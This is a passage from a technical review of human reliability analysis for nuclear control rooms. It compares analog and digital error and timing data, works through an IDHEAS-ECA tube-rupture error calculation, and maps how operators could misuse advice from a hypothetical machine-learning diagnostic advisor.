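Better matching of plants and scenarios would not separate the effects of screens, soft controls, filtered alarms and computerized procedures, because "digital" in these data means all of them at once. Comparing error rates in the 11 tube ruptures with a failed procedure system against those in the other tube rupture runs could help separate the effect of the procedures from the rest, but the published counts pool all the scenarios.

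Park and colleagues used analog data for the planning and procedure rows of the HuREX column in the NRC report, because they wanted to compare those rows with an experiment that used paper procedures. The table marks these entries clearly, but an analyst who copied the whole column for a digital control room would take the HEP for transferring between steps as 0.056 (4 errors in 71 tasks), while Kim's base value for the digital room is 0.0216.

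### Time to reach a diagnosis

A correct diagnosis can still come too late. Kim and colleagues measured the time from the reactor trip until the crew completed the diagnostic procedure. The mean was 8.17 minutes in the APR1400, which they compared with 5.81 minutes in OPERA (Operator Performance and Reliability Analysis), an older database of simulated emergencies in analog control rooms.

Kim and colleagues attribute the extra time to the computer-based procedure, in which operators have to click every instruction they have carried out. Clicking stops operators from skipping steps at will, and Kim and colleagues think it also makes crews more alike. They report that the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) fell from 0.530 to 0.354.

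Most of that fall comes from the longer mean. Multiplying by the mean gives a standard deviation of 3.08 minutes in the analog rooms and 2.89 in the digital one, so the spread in minutes barely changed. The explanation about clicking would be more convincing if that spread had also shrunk.

What matters for a risk assessment is the chance that a crew exceeds the time available. Kim and colleagues fit a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of slow crews, to the digital times. If the analog times followed a curve of the same kind with the mean and spread in OPERA, then:

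| Time available | Analog crews too late | Digital crews too late |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.6% | 2.2% |
| 20 minutes | 0.31% | 0.20% |

The digital crews do worse than the analog crews with 15 minutes available because they are slower on average, but better with 20 minutes because fewer of them are extremely slow relative to the average. The two curves cross at about 17 minutes. These percentages depend on the tails of the fitted curves, where there are few observations, so they should not be used in a PRA as they stand. They do illustrate why the mean alone is not enough to judge how a digital room affects timely diagnosis.

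The confounding is worse here than for the error rates, because OPERA is a separate database and diagnostic procedures vary in length between plants. Nobody has published the obvious test, a trial in which the same crews use the APR1400 procedures with and without the clicking.

American timing data also favour analog controls, though again with reservations. Ulrich and Boring (2018), in *Expanding GOMS-HRA from Analog to Digital Human-Machine Interfaces*, compared 253 analog and 179 digital timings from two studies of turbine startup at similar plants. The digital timings were longer overall, and significantly longer for four of six task types. Steps with an explicit instruction to navigate to a display took about 30 seconds on average.

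Ulrich and Boring warn that the analog group had trained extensively on its interface, while the digital group had only a short session beforehand. They argue that unfamiliarity cannot fully explain the delay because it varied between kinds of task. This argument seems weak, since an unfamiliar interface would also slow some tasks more than others. One of the four slower tasks was giving and receiving instructions, which should depend little on the interface. This suggests that the two groups also differed in some other way.

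### When crews make no errors at all

The HuREX data contain few observations of diagnosis, the task that matters most in a tube rupture. The 165 digital records include only 12 opportunities of the type "diagnosing", for which Park and colleagues give the example of a crew discussing which steam generator is faulted. The crews made no errors in these 12, so dividing errors by opportunities gives an HEP of 0/12, or zero, which is unsuitable for a risk assessment.

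Park and colleagues therefore also give a Bayesian estimate, which combines the data with a prior, meaning a starting assumption about the HEP. They describe the prior as non-informative. Their results match the Jeffreys prior, which has the same effect as adding half an error and half a success to the data:

mean HEP = (errors + 0.5) / (opportunities + 1) = 0.5 / 13 = 0.0385

A reader can also calculate the number of opportunities from the mean. If the mean is 0.0385 and there were no errors, there were about 0.5/0.0385 − 1 = 12 opportunities.

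Crews made no errors in the 12 diagnoses, so the estimate of nearly 4% reflects the small sample rather than observed errors. If the true HEP were 0.1, crews would still complete 12 diagnoses without an error 28% of the time (0.9¹²). Park and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.00016 to 0.145, with the upper bound about 900 times the lower.

With so few data, the choice of prior also matters. A uniform prior, which treats every HEP from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives 1/14, or 0.071. This is nearly twice the HEP from the first prior, although both priors are standard and are applied to the same crew behaviour. If tube ruptures happened once in 200 reactor-years, as in the earlier example, the first prior would imply a misdiagnosed rupture about once in 5,200 reactor-years, and the uniform prior about once in 2,800.

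Comparing two such estimates can mislead even more. On a smaller simulator, licensed operators made no errors in 17 diagnoses, for a mean HEP of 0.028. This is lower than 0.0385 only because the operators made five more diagnoses, since neither group made an error. It would take about 500 opportunities with no errors to bring the mean down to 0.001.

More training records would help, but crews face a real diagnostic problem only once or twice in a session. Experiments with diagnostic aids are limited in the same way. An analyst can use the 12 successes only as a loose check on an HEP estimated by other means.

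### Workload on panels and touchscreens

The NRC ran its own comparison with 48 former operators, reported in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF)* (Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2023). The operators worked in 24 two-person crews, with a researcher acting as the senior operator who gave the orders. Fifteen crews used a full-size analog simulator and nine used a set of eight touchscreens. Each crew responded to a loss of alternating-current power in a session of about an hour.

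Workload was higher at the analog panels on most measures. Operators there rated their workload higher during the scenario for all three kinds of task (checking, detecting a change and operating a control), and their brain activity rose further from its resting level. Frustration, however, was higher on the touchscreens, averaging 34.7 out of 100 compared with 17.8 at the panels. The test statistic reported for this difference (F = 0.12) is far too small to be significant, but it is probably a misprint, since the reported averages and spreads imply a value of about 7.

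Operators at the touchscreens also asked for instructions to be repeated more often, an average of 6.1 times compared with 2.0. This could point to a communication problem with screens, but the tasks also differed. Steps that required operators to watch for a change generally prompted the most requests, and they made up 16 of the 48 steps in the touchscreen procedure, compared with 6 of the 69 in the analog procedure.

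Other differences make the workload results hard to interpret. The two simulators represented different plants. The analog crews had more steps to complete and more panels to cover on foot, and they were about ten years older on average. Touchscreen operators filled in the frustration questionnaire after each kind of task, while analog operators did so once at the end. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the differences in procedure and complexity may account for the workload results.

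The experiment cannot provide an error rate for either room. The analog simulator could not record the operators' actions in enough detail, so Hughes and colleagues measured performance by how well the crews communicated. They conclude only that researchers can use digital simulators to study trends and can, under some conditions, generalize those trends to analog rooms.

Not every study uses the label "digital" for the same kind of interface. The NRC's touchscreens showed pictures of analog panels, with none of the summary displays or computerized procedures of an APR1400. In Ulrich and Boring's study, the *analog* group also used images of panels on glass screens. A reviewer who pooled results by label would therefore count much the same interface as digital in one study and analog in the other.

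### Errors when the controls are automatic

Idaho National Laboratory set up the Simplified Human Error Experimental Program (SHEEP) to gather data in quantities that full-size simulators cannot supply. Its database covers 36 licensed Korean operators and 36 nuclear engineering students, who each worked alone on either Rancor, the simplified simulator that Hall's team also used, or the more complex Compact Nuclear Simulator. Rancor can provide data on 12 of the 22 HuREX task types, and the Compact Nuclear Simulator on 16.

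Park and colleagues used the Rancor startups to study automation. In one version, the participant set a target and the computer moved the control rods. In another, the participant moved the rods by hand. In a third, the participant controlled the feedwater by hand. The researchers coded each relevant task as automated or manual, coded whether the participant made an error, and ran a logistic regression:

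| Group | Published "regression coefficient" | Significant at the 90% level |
|---|---|---|
| Operators and students | 2.651 | Yes |
| Students | 4.119 | Yes |
| Operators | 1.683 | No |

They interpret these figures as ratios, so that automation made the HEP 2.651 times as high overall and 4.119 times as high for students. But a coefficient in a logistic regression is not a ratio of HEPs. The model is:

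ln(HEP / (1 − HEP)) = a + b × automation

Here "automation" is 1 for an automated task and 0 for a manual one, and b is its coefficient. HEP / (1 − HEP) is the odds of an error. Automation multiplies these odds by e^b, the odds ratio. When errors are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the HEPs.

Suppose that the HEP for a manual task is 0.02. The overall result then has two possible meanings:

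| Meaning of 2.651 | Odds ratio | HEP with automation | Ratio of HEPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an odds ratio | 2.651 | 0.051 | 2.6 |
| It is the coefficient b | 14.2 | 0.224 | 11.2 |

Taken literally, the label implies that automation raises the HEP elevenfold. For students, it implies an odds ratio of about 61.

The figures are probably mislabeled odds ratios. Park and colleagues report a correlation of only 0.066 between automation and error. If three tasks in ten were automated, again with a manual HEP of 0.02, an odds ratio of 2.651 would produce a correlation of about 0.08, which is much closer to the reported value than the 0.34 or so produced by an odds ratio of 14.2. If the figures are odds ratios, interpreting them as ratios of HEPs is roughly right, and only the label is wrong.

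A higher error rate per task would not necessarily make an automated startup more error-prone, because automatic rod control involves fewer tasks than manual control. For example, if a startup took 4 tasks with automation and 10 without, and a participant made one error in each, the error rate per task would be two and a half times as high with automation, but the number of errors per startup would be the same. A PRA needs the probability that the startup goes wrong, which this analysis does not estimate. The regression also appears to treat each task as independent, although the same people performed many of them.

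Park and colleagues propose a plausible mechanism. While the computer raised the reactor's power, the participant was supposed to watch the core temperature and keep it below 399 °C with the bypass valves. Many students stopped watching, and the reactor tripped if the temperature rose too far.

Park and colleagues suggest that expertise may protect operators, because the effect was not significant for them, but the errors they list for the fully automatic startup give reason for doubt. Three of the 15 operators checked the rising temperature too late, and three of the 15 students checked it late or not at all. Six operators tripped the reactor, compared with three students. The operators' estimate of 1.683 is also in the same direction as the students'. A non-significant result in so small a group is compatible with no effect and with a fairly large one, and the analysis does not test whether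 the two groups differ.

### Why neither kind of room always wins

Porthin, Liinasuo and Kling (2020) reviewed the wider literature in *Effects of digitalization of nuclear power plant control rooms on human reliability* and concluded that neither analog nor digital rooms are always better. Digital rooms can offer features that reduce errors, but they can also add complexity, work to manage the interface and error-prone ways of working together. A few of these effects seem universal, but most depend on the design. The main groups of performance influencing factors (PIFs) still seem relevant, with training, procedures and task complexity among the most important, although analysts may need to define, measure and weight them differently.

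The SHEEP results fit this conclusion. In dynamic manipulation, where operators have to keep adjusting a control as the plant responds, licensed operators made errors in 35% of the tasks on Rancor (15 of 43) and in 0.8% on the Compact Nuclear Simulator (1 of 128), although both are screen-based. The HuREX rate on the full APR1400 simulator was 5.2%. Differences in the plant model, the scenario and the design of the controls evidently changed the error rate by far more than the factor of two between the Korean analog and digital control rooms.

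Some of the design features responsible are known, at least from operators' experience. *Extracting Human Reliability Findings from Human Factors Studies* (Medema, Mohon and Boring, 2021) re-examined twelve control-room studies at Idaho National Laboratory. On some screens, critical readings disappeared when operators zoomed in to make the text legible. Crowded displays and vendors' labels that did not match the plant's terms also raised concern. Operators valued overview screens they could read from across the room, and eye-tracking suggested that these helped them keep watching the whole process while working on one part of it.

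The Idaho studies aimed to improve designs and did not measure HEPs, so analysts cannot use them to weight any of these features. They are more useful for deciding what to ask about a particular room. For example, operators recommended keeping physical controls in a fixed place for urgent actions, so that they could find the controls at once and a colleague could easily check what they were doing. A room with such controls is partly analog by design, and an analyst would have to assess the urgent actions separately from those performed on screens.

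## How IDHEAS turns a task into an error probability

In 2006 the NRC's commissioners asked an advisory committee to help find either a single HRA model for the agency or guidance on when to use each model. The staff responded with a general framework, the NRC's *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (2021), from which the agency can develop methods for particular uses. One of these methods, IDHEAS-ECA, simplifies the framework's model of human thinking and adds tables of numbers so that an analyst can calculate an HEP by hand or with the NRC's software.

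Before calculating anything, the analyst writes out the scenario as a story with a timeline, defines the human failure event and picks out its critical tasks. A task is critical if failing it makes the whole action fail. Xing and colleagues advise starting with the whole action as one critical task and splitting it only where the context changes. The analyst then decides how each critical task could fail and which features of the context make failure more likely.

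### Functions, processors and failure modes

Each of the five macrocognitive functions in IDHEAS has several processors, the steps by which people carry it out:

| Function | What it covers | Processors |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Noticing cues and gathering information | Know what to look for; choose and attend to sources; perceive and classify the information; verify it; retain or communicate it |
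| Understanding | Fitting the information together to make sense of the situation | Select data; choose or adapt a mental model; combine data and model; verify and revise the result; pass it on |
| Decision-making | Choosing, planning and weighing options | Set up how to decide; manage goals and criteria; gather data; decide; evaluate the decision; communicate and authorize it |
| Action execution | Changing something in the plant | Assess the plan; develop or adapt the sequence of actions; prepare; carry it out; verify and adjust |
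| Interteam coordination | Work between separate teams | Set up the teamwork; manage information; keep a shared picture; manage resources; plan joint work; carry out commands; verify and correct |

Each function has one cognitive failure mode, which the analyst includes only if the task needs that function. The analyst can use the processors to check this choice. For example, failure of understanding does not apply to closing a valve if the task requires no new interpretation of the plant.

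Each failure mode assumes that the functions before it succeeded, which keeps an analyst from counting one mistake twice. Suppose a crew isolates the wrong steam generator. The crew failed at detection if nobody noticed the radiation alarm on the leaking generator, and at understanding if it had all the right readings but still drew the wrong conclusion.

The fifth failure mode applies only to work between teams, such as the control room crew and the operators on the plant floor. Work within one crew falls under the other four functions. For example, a reactor operator who tells the supervisor the wrong steam generator level has made a detection error, because communicating the reading is one of the detection processors. A missed cross-check between two people at the panels therefore has no failure mode of its own and can affect the HEP only through the context or the credit the analyst gives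 for recovery.

### Twenty factors and their attributes

IDHEAS-ECA describes the context with 20 PIFs in four categories:

| Category | PIFs |
|---|---|
| Environment and situation | Accessibility and habitability of the workplace; visibility; noise; cold, heat and humidity; resistance to movement |
| System | Transparency of the plant's systems and controls; human-system interface; equipment and tools |
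| Personnel | Staffing; procedures; training; teamwork and organization; work processes |
| Task | Information availability and reliability; scenario familiarity; task complexity; multitasking, interruption and distraction; mental fatigue; time pressure and stress; physical demands |

"Poor interface" is too vague to put a number on, so each PIF has a list of attributes, which are specific problems an analyst can look for. The interface PIF has 15 attributes. An indicator that resembles its neighbours makes detection errors 1.5 times as likely. Control labels that disagree with the procedure make execution errors 5 times as likely, and an unclear division of work between the operator and the automation makes them 9 times as likely.

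Every attribute makes errors more likely. Good training or a good display can only remove an attribute or reduce its effect, so better conditions cannot lower an HEP below a fixed minimum.

The numbers vary in quality. Xing and colleagues took them from a database of human error data available in July 2019, relying most on data from plant operations and least on laboratory experiments with students. They filled gaps by interpolation and judgment. They used 1.1 as a placeholder weight for attributes known to matter but without numerical data, and 1.2 for attributes whose data do not convert into error rates. All six staffing attributes have a weight of 1.1.

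### The calculation

The overall HEP combines two ways to fail:

P = 1 − (1 − Pc) × (1 − Pt)

P is the probability of the human failure event. Pc is the probability of a cognitive failure, assuming the crew has enough time. Pt is the probability that the crew runs out of time while working at a normal pace without complications. Stress from a shortage of time belongs in Pc, because time pressure is a PIF.

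**Time.** Both the time the crew needs (Treq) and the time the plant allows (Tavail) are uncertain, so the analyst gives each a probability distribution:

Pt = P(Treq > Tavail) = ∫ [1 − F(t)] × f(t) dt, for t from 0 to infinity

F(t) is the probability that the crew has finished by time t, and f(t) is the probability density of the time available. The integral adds up, over every possible deadline, the chance that the deadline arrives while the crew is still working. Xing and colleagues recommend a log-normal distribution for the time needed. If an analyst has only a typical time for a control-room action, they suggest using it as the median, with a standard deviation of 0.28 for the logarithm of the time. 95% of crews would then finish within about 1.6 times the median.

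**Base HEP.** The cognitive part starts with three base PIFs, which set a base HEP for each failure mode:

Pbase = 1 − (1 − Pinf) × (1 − Psf) × (1 − Ptc)

Pinf, Psf and Ptc are the table values for information availability and reliability, scenario familiarity, and task complexity. A base PIF with no applicable attribute contributes zero. If all three contribute zero, the analyst instead uses a minimum of 0.0001 for detection and execution, and 0.001 for understanding, decision-making and interteam coordination.

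**Weights and recovery.** The other 17 PIFs modify the base HEP:

Pcfm = Pbase × [1 + (w1 − 1) + (w2 − 1) + … + (wn − 1)] / Re

Pcfm is the probability of one cognitive failure mode, and n is the number of attributes from these 17 PIFs that apply to it. Each weight w is the error rate with the attribute present divided by the error rate without it. The formula adds the effects of the weights. Two attributes with weights of 3 and 5 make the failure 7 times as likely, whereas multiplying them would make it 15 times as likely.

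Re is the recovery factor, and 1/Re is the probability that the crew fails to correct an error. With an Re of 5, the crew fails to correct one error in five. The default is 1, which gives no credit for recovery. An analyst may use a higher value only if the crew can still go back and do the task correctly, has a cue that something is wrong, has someone responsible for watching for that cue, and has enough time.

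Xing and colleagues give no reference values for Re. They also warn that the tables already reflect people who checked their own work or had a colleague check it, so extra credit for ordinary checking would count it twice.

**Combining the failure modes.** The probability that a critical task fails (Pct) is the probability that at least one of its failure modes occurs. Pc is the probability that at least one critical task fails:

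Pct = 1 − (1 − Pcfm1) × (1 − Pcfm2) × …

Pc = 1 − (1 − Pct1) × (1 − Pct2) × …

When the probabilities are small, these results are close to simple sums.

### A tube rupture worked through

Xing and colleagues give two complete examples, both for other events, but their tables can be used to calculate an illustrative HEP for a tube rupture. Suppose the human failure event is failure to identify and isolate the ruptured steam generator within three hours, roughly the time given to the analysts in Liao's test. The crew has no AI advisor, all the instruments work, and the procedures are clear. The crew operates every valve from the control room, so interteam coordination does not apply. The whole response is one critical task.

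| Failure mode | Attribute chosen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Several competing signals, but fewer than seven | 0.003 |
| Understanding | None, because the procedure makes the diagnosis straightforward | 0.001 (minimum) |
| Decision-making | A transfer to another procedure step based on a few cues | 0.0045 |
| Action execution | None, because isolation takes a few simple steps | 0.0001 (minimum) |

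No other PIF applies and Re is 1, so:

Pc = 1 − 0.997 × 0.999 × 0.9955 × 0.9999 = 0.0086

If the median crew needs 30 minutes, with the suggested spread of 0.28, and the time available has a median of three hours and a spread of 0.15, Pt is less than one in 10 million. The overall HEP is then 0.0086, or about one failure in 120 tube ruptures.

Time would matter more in a faster accident. If the median time available were one hour, Pt would be 0.015 and the overall HEP 0.023, with most of the risk coming from crews running out of time rather than making errors. Treating the hour as an exact deadline would lower Pt to 0.007. Xing and colleagues allow a single value when the analyst cannot estimate a range, but caution that doing so underestimates Pt.

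Now suppose that the radiation alarm appears on a crowded screen where it is hard to pick out. This interface attribute has a weight of 3 for detection and no effect on the other failure modes:

Pcfm for detection = 0.003 × [1 + (3 − 1)] / 1 = 0.009

Pc = 1 − 0.991 × 0.999 × 0.9955 × 0.9999 = 0.0145

The crew is three times as likely to fail at detection, but the overall HEP rises by only 70% because the probabilities of the other failure modes stay the same.

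An analyst's choices can matter more than the display. Each row here changes the original calculation as described:

| Change | Overall HEP |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0086 |
| Alarm hard to pick out | 0.0145 |
| Alarm hard to pick out, with a recovery factor of 5 for detection | 0.0074 |
| Diagnosis rated as combining two relations | 0.027 |
| Scenario rated as trained on but infrequently performed | 0.029 |

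The last two ratings are both defensible. To find the leaking generator, a crew may have to relate radiation readings to water levels, which could count as two relations. Crews practise tube ruptures in the simulator but rarely meet one in the plant, so "infrequently performed" also seems fair. However, Xing and colleagues treat scenario familiarity as having no effect in their example of a rare emergency, because operators are trained for it. Two careful analysts' estimates could therefore differ by a factor of three even before they consider the screens.

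The analyst has just as much freedom in choosing the recovery factor. A value of 5 more than cancels the effect of the poor display and is well within the range of 2 to 20 that experts estimated for an earlier version of IDHEAS. That range applied to licensed crews following well-practised control-room procedures, but here the analyst would still have to justify the number without a table of values.

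The minimum values limit what the method can show about operator support. Failure of understanding is already at its minimum of 0.001 in the original calculation, so a diagnostic aid that made the diagnosis easier would not change that number unless the analyst credited the aid with helping the crew recover from errors.

### Digital features and soft controls

The calculation accounts for digital equipment through the same attributes. In *Application of Human Reliability Analysis to DI&C Control Room Modernization*, Xing and Chang examined which processors each feature of digital instrumentation and control (DI&C) might cause to fail. IDHEAS-G calls these more specific failures detailed failure modes.

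For example, if an alarm system shows its messages in a scrolling list, an operator may not attend to the list, or may see an alarm and classify it wrongly. Both are detailed failure modes of detection. Xing and Chang link them to two interface attributes: poor salience, which was also used in the tube rupture calculation, and related information scattered across displays. Complex rules for ranking alarms could lead the operator to set the wrong priorities, a failure Xing and Chang link to highly complex detection criteria. That attribute has a base HEP of 0.01, over three times the detection value in the original calculation.

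Xing and Chang also analysed two cases adapted from real events with digital equipment. Both involved simple actions that people perform very reliably with physical knobs, dials and indicators. With soft controls, people lost the feedback of seeing and feeling a control move. Colleagues' checks disappeared or became less effective, and the system's behaviour could be harder to follow. The digital system also processed commands faster, so people had less opportunity to notice and correct an error before it had consequences.

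Both cases concerned people maintaining or operating the digital systems themselves, not a crew operating a reactor from the control room. The recovery analysis covered only those people and left out any later response by a reactor crew. To make the cases generic, Xing and Chang removed so much detail that they could not assess many of the PIFs. They acknowledge that this may hide benefits. In one case, for example, the designers had removed indicator lights to reduce the work of monitoring them.

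If the same weaknesses affected the valves in a tube rupture, inadequate feedback from a control would have a weight of 4.5 for execution. Missing or ineffective peer-checking has a weight of 10 for execution if the analyst records it under work processes, but the lack of a peer check has the placeholder weight of 1.1 under staffing.

| Lost peer-checking recorded under | Probability of execution failure | Overall HEP |
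|---|---|---|
| Work processes | 0.0001 × (1 + 3.5 + 9) = 0.00135 | 0.0098 |
| Staffing | 0.0001 × (1 + 3.5 + 0.1) = 0.00046 | 0.0089 |

The two rows may describe the same problem, but their probabilities of an execution failure differ by a factor of three. An analyst could argue that the staffing entry applies when a person is missing and the work-process entry applies when people fail to perform a check, but a soft control that a colleague cannot easily see fits neither description well.

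In both rows the overall HEP rises only slightly because execution starts from a minimum of just 0.0001. If that minimum is too low for operating a valve from a screen, the effect of soft controls may be larger than these rows show.

### How far the method is technology-neutral

Xing and colleagues describe IDHEAS-ECA as technology-neutral and include digital control rooms in its scope. Xing and Chang make the same claim "in principle" and call their analysis preliminary. The claim is convincing for the functions, which crews need in any control room, but less convincing for the error probabilities, partly because of the method's level of detail.

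The risk consultant John Stetkar reviewed a draft of IDHEAS-ECA for the NRC in *Comments on RIL-2020-02* (2020). He pointed out that IDHEAS-G has 68 detailed failure modes, 16 of them for detection alone, while IDHEAS-ECA has five in total. He understood the wish for simplicity but could not see how five would support a thorough evaluation of how people think and err. The final version kept the same five failure modes.

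Xing and Chang's work makes this objection more serious for digital control rooms. They conclude that digital and analog equipment may cause errors in different processors of the same function. IDHEAS-ECA uses the processors only to check which failure modes apply and does not give them separate probabilities. An operator who overlooks an alarm list and one who misclassifies an alarm have both failed at detection, and the results differ only if the analyst chooses different attributes for the two errors. An analyst who wants to know which part of a new display to fix would need the detailed failure modes as well as the HEP.

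Stetkar also objected that the draft seemed to treat the PRA model as fixed, with HRA analysts only supplying probabilities for events already in it. He wanted them to look for variations of the scenario that might create new human failure events. The NRC agreed, and the final version tells analysts to search for such variations and to record distractions elsewhere in the plant, even when they are not in the PRA model. This matters for new technology because a computer system can fail in ways that are not in the original model.

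Other HRA methods offer little support for the structure of the formula. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) reviewed established methods for the NRC in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors* and interviewed eight experts who had developed or studied them. None of the methods separates base PIFs from the others as IDHEAS does. Baweja and colleagues say that more data are needed to justify the separation, though they do not conclude that it is wrong.

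The separation has a large effect on the calculated HEP. A hard-to-see alarm multiplies the base HEP. When there are several competing signals, it raises the detection HEP from 0.003 to 0.009. On a task with no base attribute, it raises the minimum from 0.0001 to 0.0003. The same flaw therefore adds 30 times as much to the error probability in the first case as in the second. That could be right, since a crowded screen may do the most harm when the operator is already overloaded, but the reviewed methods provide no evidence for it.

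Adding the weights has better support. Most of the older methods multiply them, and their developers generally told Baweja and colleagues that this was a matter of historical convention. The papers that examine the question directly seem to favour addition. However, most of the developers also believed that PIFs influence one another, which a simple sum cannot represent. Addition can also produce a probability above 1. For understanding, an unfamiliar scenario has a base HEP of 0.1 and a procedure that does not match the situation has a weight of 17, which gives 1.7 unless the analyst or the software caps it.

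Xing and colleagues compare IDHEAS-ECA and SPAR-H results for a failure to start feed-and-bleed cooling. In this emergency measure, the crew pumps water into the reactor and releases it through relief valves because the steam generators have no feedwater. IDHEAS-ECA gives an HEP of 0.0082 and SPAR-H gives 0.02. The geometric mean of ten industry estimates is 0.013.

These numbers are fairly close, but the two methods derive them from different factors. SPAR-H starts at 0.001, multiplies by 10 for barely adequate time and by 2 for stress, and leaves diagnosis out because the need for action is obvious. In the IDHEAS-ECA analysis, running out of time contributes only 0.00005, and most of the HEP comes from detection and execution. A better display of the steam generator levels could lower the IDHEAS-ECA estimate but would not change the SPAR-H one. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that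 either method could predict the effect of a new interface.

Measured error rates are a more direct check. On the digital APR1400 simulator, Korean crews had a base HEP of 0.0216 for transferring between procedure steps and 0.00535 for a simple manipulation such as closing a valve. The corresponding values in the tube rupture calculation are 0.0045 and 0.0001, about 5 and 50 times lower.

Part of the gap exists because the Korean values include errors that crews may still correct, whereas IDHEAS-ECA estimates the failure of the whole critical task. If crews corrected four out of five wrong transfers in time, the two transfer values would roughly agree. For valves, crews would have to correct about 98% of their errors. They could do so when a wrong valve position soon shows up in the plant's readings, but 98% is a high rate to assume for soft controls if they weaken feedback and peer-checking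 as Xing and Chang describe.

The comparison casts doubt on the IDHEAS-ECA minimum for execution, which an analyst would use for simple actions in both analog and digital rooms. The gap does not mean that the IDHEAS-ECA values suit analog rooms better, since the Korean analog data gave an even higher rate for transfers.

The NRC lists validation of the IDHEAS-G calculation and the treatment of errors of commission among the areas that need further research. In 2019, six analysts used the IDHEAS-ECA software to estimate HEPs for emergency actions with portable equipment, but they chose attributes without first analyzing the scenario and task. The exercise confirmed only that people can use the tables and software to produce an HEP. Xing and colleagues say it neither verified nor validated the method.

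## Failure modes when operators read machine-learning advice

Suppose that the control room in the tube rupture example has an AI advisor. A trained model reads the plant's instruments and displays this list:

| Likely event | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Tube rupture in steam generator B | 86% |
| Tube rupture in steam generator A | 9% |
| Another kind of coolant leak | 5% |

In a hypothetical example, a machine-learning advisor diagnoses a steam generator tube rupture with 86% confidence, and the crew still decides which generator to isolate. The confidence figure is well calibrated if diagnoses shown at 86% are right about 86 times in 100. Real tube ruptures are too rare to check this, so developers would have to rely mostly on simulated ones.

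IDHEAS has no separate failure mode for misreading such a list. An analyst would have to assign the crew's errors to the existing modes and could best judge the fit by examining the processors.

### What can go wrong at each processor

The middle column of each table below applies a processor to the advisor, and the right column gives the closest detailed failure mode from the NRC's general IDHEAS framework. The errors are hypothetical.

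**Detection**

| Processor | Possible error with the advisor | Closest failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Know what to look for | The advisor shows no fault, so nobody checks the radiation monitors | Detection not initiated |
| Choose and attend to sources | The operator watches the advisor and neglects the plant displays | Attending to the wrong source |
| Perceive and classify | The operator treats "rupture in B" as a plant measurement | Cue misperceived or wrongly classified |
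| Verify | A colleague confirms the diagnosis by reading the same list | Failure to peer-check |
| Retain or communicate | The operator reports a rupture in B without mentioning that this came from the advisor | Information miscommunicated |

Operators can easily mistake the advisor's output for a measurement because the list appears on a screen among real measurements. A radiation monitor gives a wrong reading only if the monitor or its signal is faulty, but the advisor can be wrong even when every instrument is right. Once the operator has reported "rupture in B" to the supervisor as if it were a reading, nobody else has a reason to question it.

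**Understanding**

| Processor | Possible error with the advisor | Closest failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Select data | The crew dismisses a reading that contradicts the top diagnosis | Critical data dismissed |
| Choose or adapt a mental model | The crew adopts the top diagnosis before forming its own | Incorrect mental model selected |
| Combine data and model | The crew counts the advisor and a monitor that feeds it as two separate pieces of evidence | Incorrect diagnosis |
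| Verify and revise | The crew stops looking because 86% seems high enough | Data collection ended too early |
| Pass it on | "Probably B" becomes "B" in the supervisor's briefing | Outcome miscommunicated |

No single instrument shows a tube rupture, so operators infer it from several signs, such as radiation in the steam lines and in the line that drains each generator. The advisor would use the same signs, so the crew would be likely to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the crew thinks the rupture is equally likely to be in generator A or B, then sees a radiation reading that is ten times as likely if the rupture is in B. The odds in favor of B are now 10 to 1, or 91%. If the advisor's ranking rests on that same reading and the crew treats it as fresh evidence of equal strength, the odds become 100 to 1, or 99%, even though the crew has learned nothing new.

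**Decision-making**

| Processor | Possible error with the advisor | Closest failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Set up how to decide | Nobody has settled who may overrule the advisor | Incorrect decision process |
| Manage goals and criteria | The crew pursues the likeliest fault and neglects a more dangerous one | Incorrect goal selected |
| Gather data | The crew consults only the readings that the advisor cites | Critical information only partly selected |
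| Decide | The crew isolates A on wrong advice, against its own reading of the plant | Inappropriate option chosen |
| Evaluate the decision | The crew does not ask what would follow if the advice were wrong | Failure to evaluate the decision's effects |
| Communicate and authorize | An operator acts on the advice without the supervisor's approval | Decision not authorized |

The NRC framework lists anchoring, a bias toward the first option a person sees, among the mechanisms behind bad decisions. A ranked list could cause anchoring because it always puts one option first. The natural safeguard is to evaluate the plan. For example, the crew could agree before isolating generator A that a continuing rise in generator B's water level would mean they had chosen the wrong one.

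**Action execution**

| Processor | Possible error with the advisor | Closest failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the plan | The operator waits for the confidence figure to rise | Delayed implementation |
| Develop or adapt the sequence | The operator follows the suggested steps although one valve is out of service | Failure to adapt the sequence |
| Prepare and coordinate | One operator follows the advisor's sequence and another follows the procedure | Failure to coordinate |
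| Carry it out | The list reorders itself and the operator selects the wrong generator | Simple action performed wrongly |
| Verify and adjust | The operator takes a cleared warning as proof of isolation | Failure to monitor the outcome |

Every processor has at least one plausible match, so the detailed list works well as a prompt for analysts and designers, but some matches are loose. For example, "failure to peer-check" suggests that nobody checked, whereas here a colleague checked against a source that could not reveal the error.

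### Five hard cases

A matching failure mode only describes an error. To explain the error, an analyst also needs a PIF attribute that names the condition that made it more likely. To quantify it, the analyst needs data on how often people make the error under that condition. The answers to these three questions can differ:

| Case | Does a failure mode describe it? | Does an attribute explain it? | Do data quantify it? |
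|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong advice | Yes | Partly | No |
| Correct advice rejected | Yes | Partly | No |
| No advice on an unfamiliar event | Yes | Partly | Only related data from other fields |
| Correct diagnosis, wrong explanation | Only once a later task fails | Partly | No |
| Advice that changes midway | Yes | Mostly | No, though the delay would be easy to measure |

The last column relies partly on Nuclear AI Wiki, an online reference compiled from six 2026 reports by Michael Hildebrandt of IFE, the Norwegian institute where Bye also works. According to its summary of the HRA report (*Report 5*), no empirical data from nuclear evaluations of AI existed as of April 2026.

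**Confident wrong advice.** The rupture is in B, but the advisor indicates A with 95% confidence and the crew isolates A. The crew failed at understanding if it came to believe that A was leaking, or at decision-making if it still thought B was leaking but deferred to the advisor.

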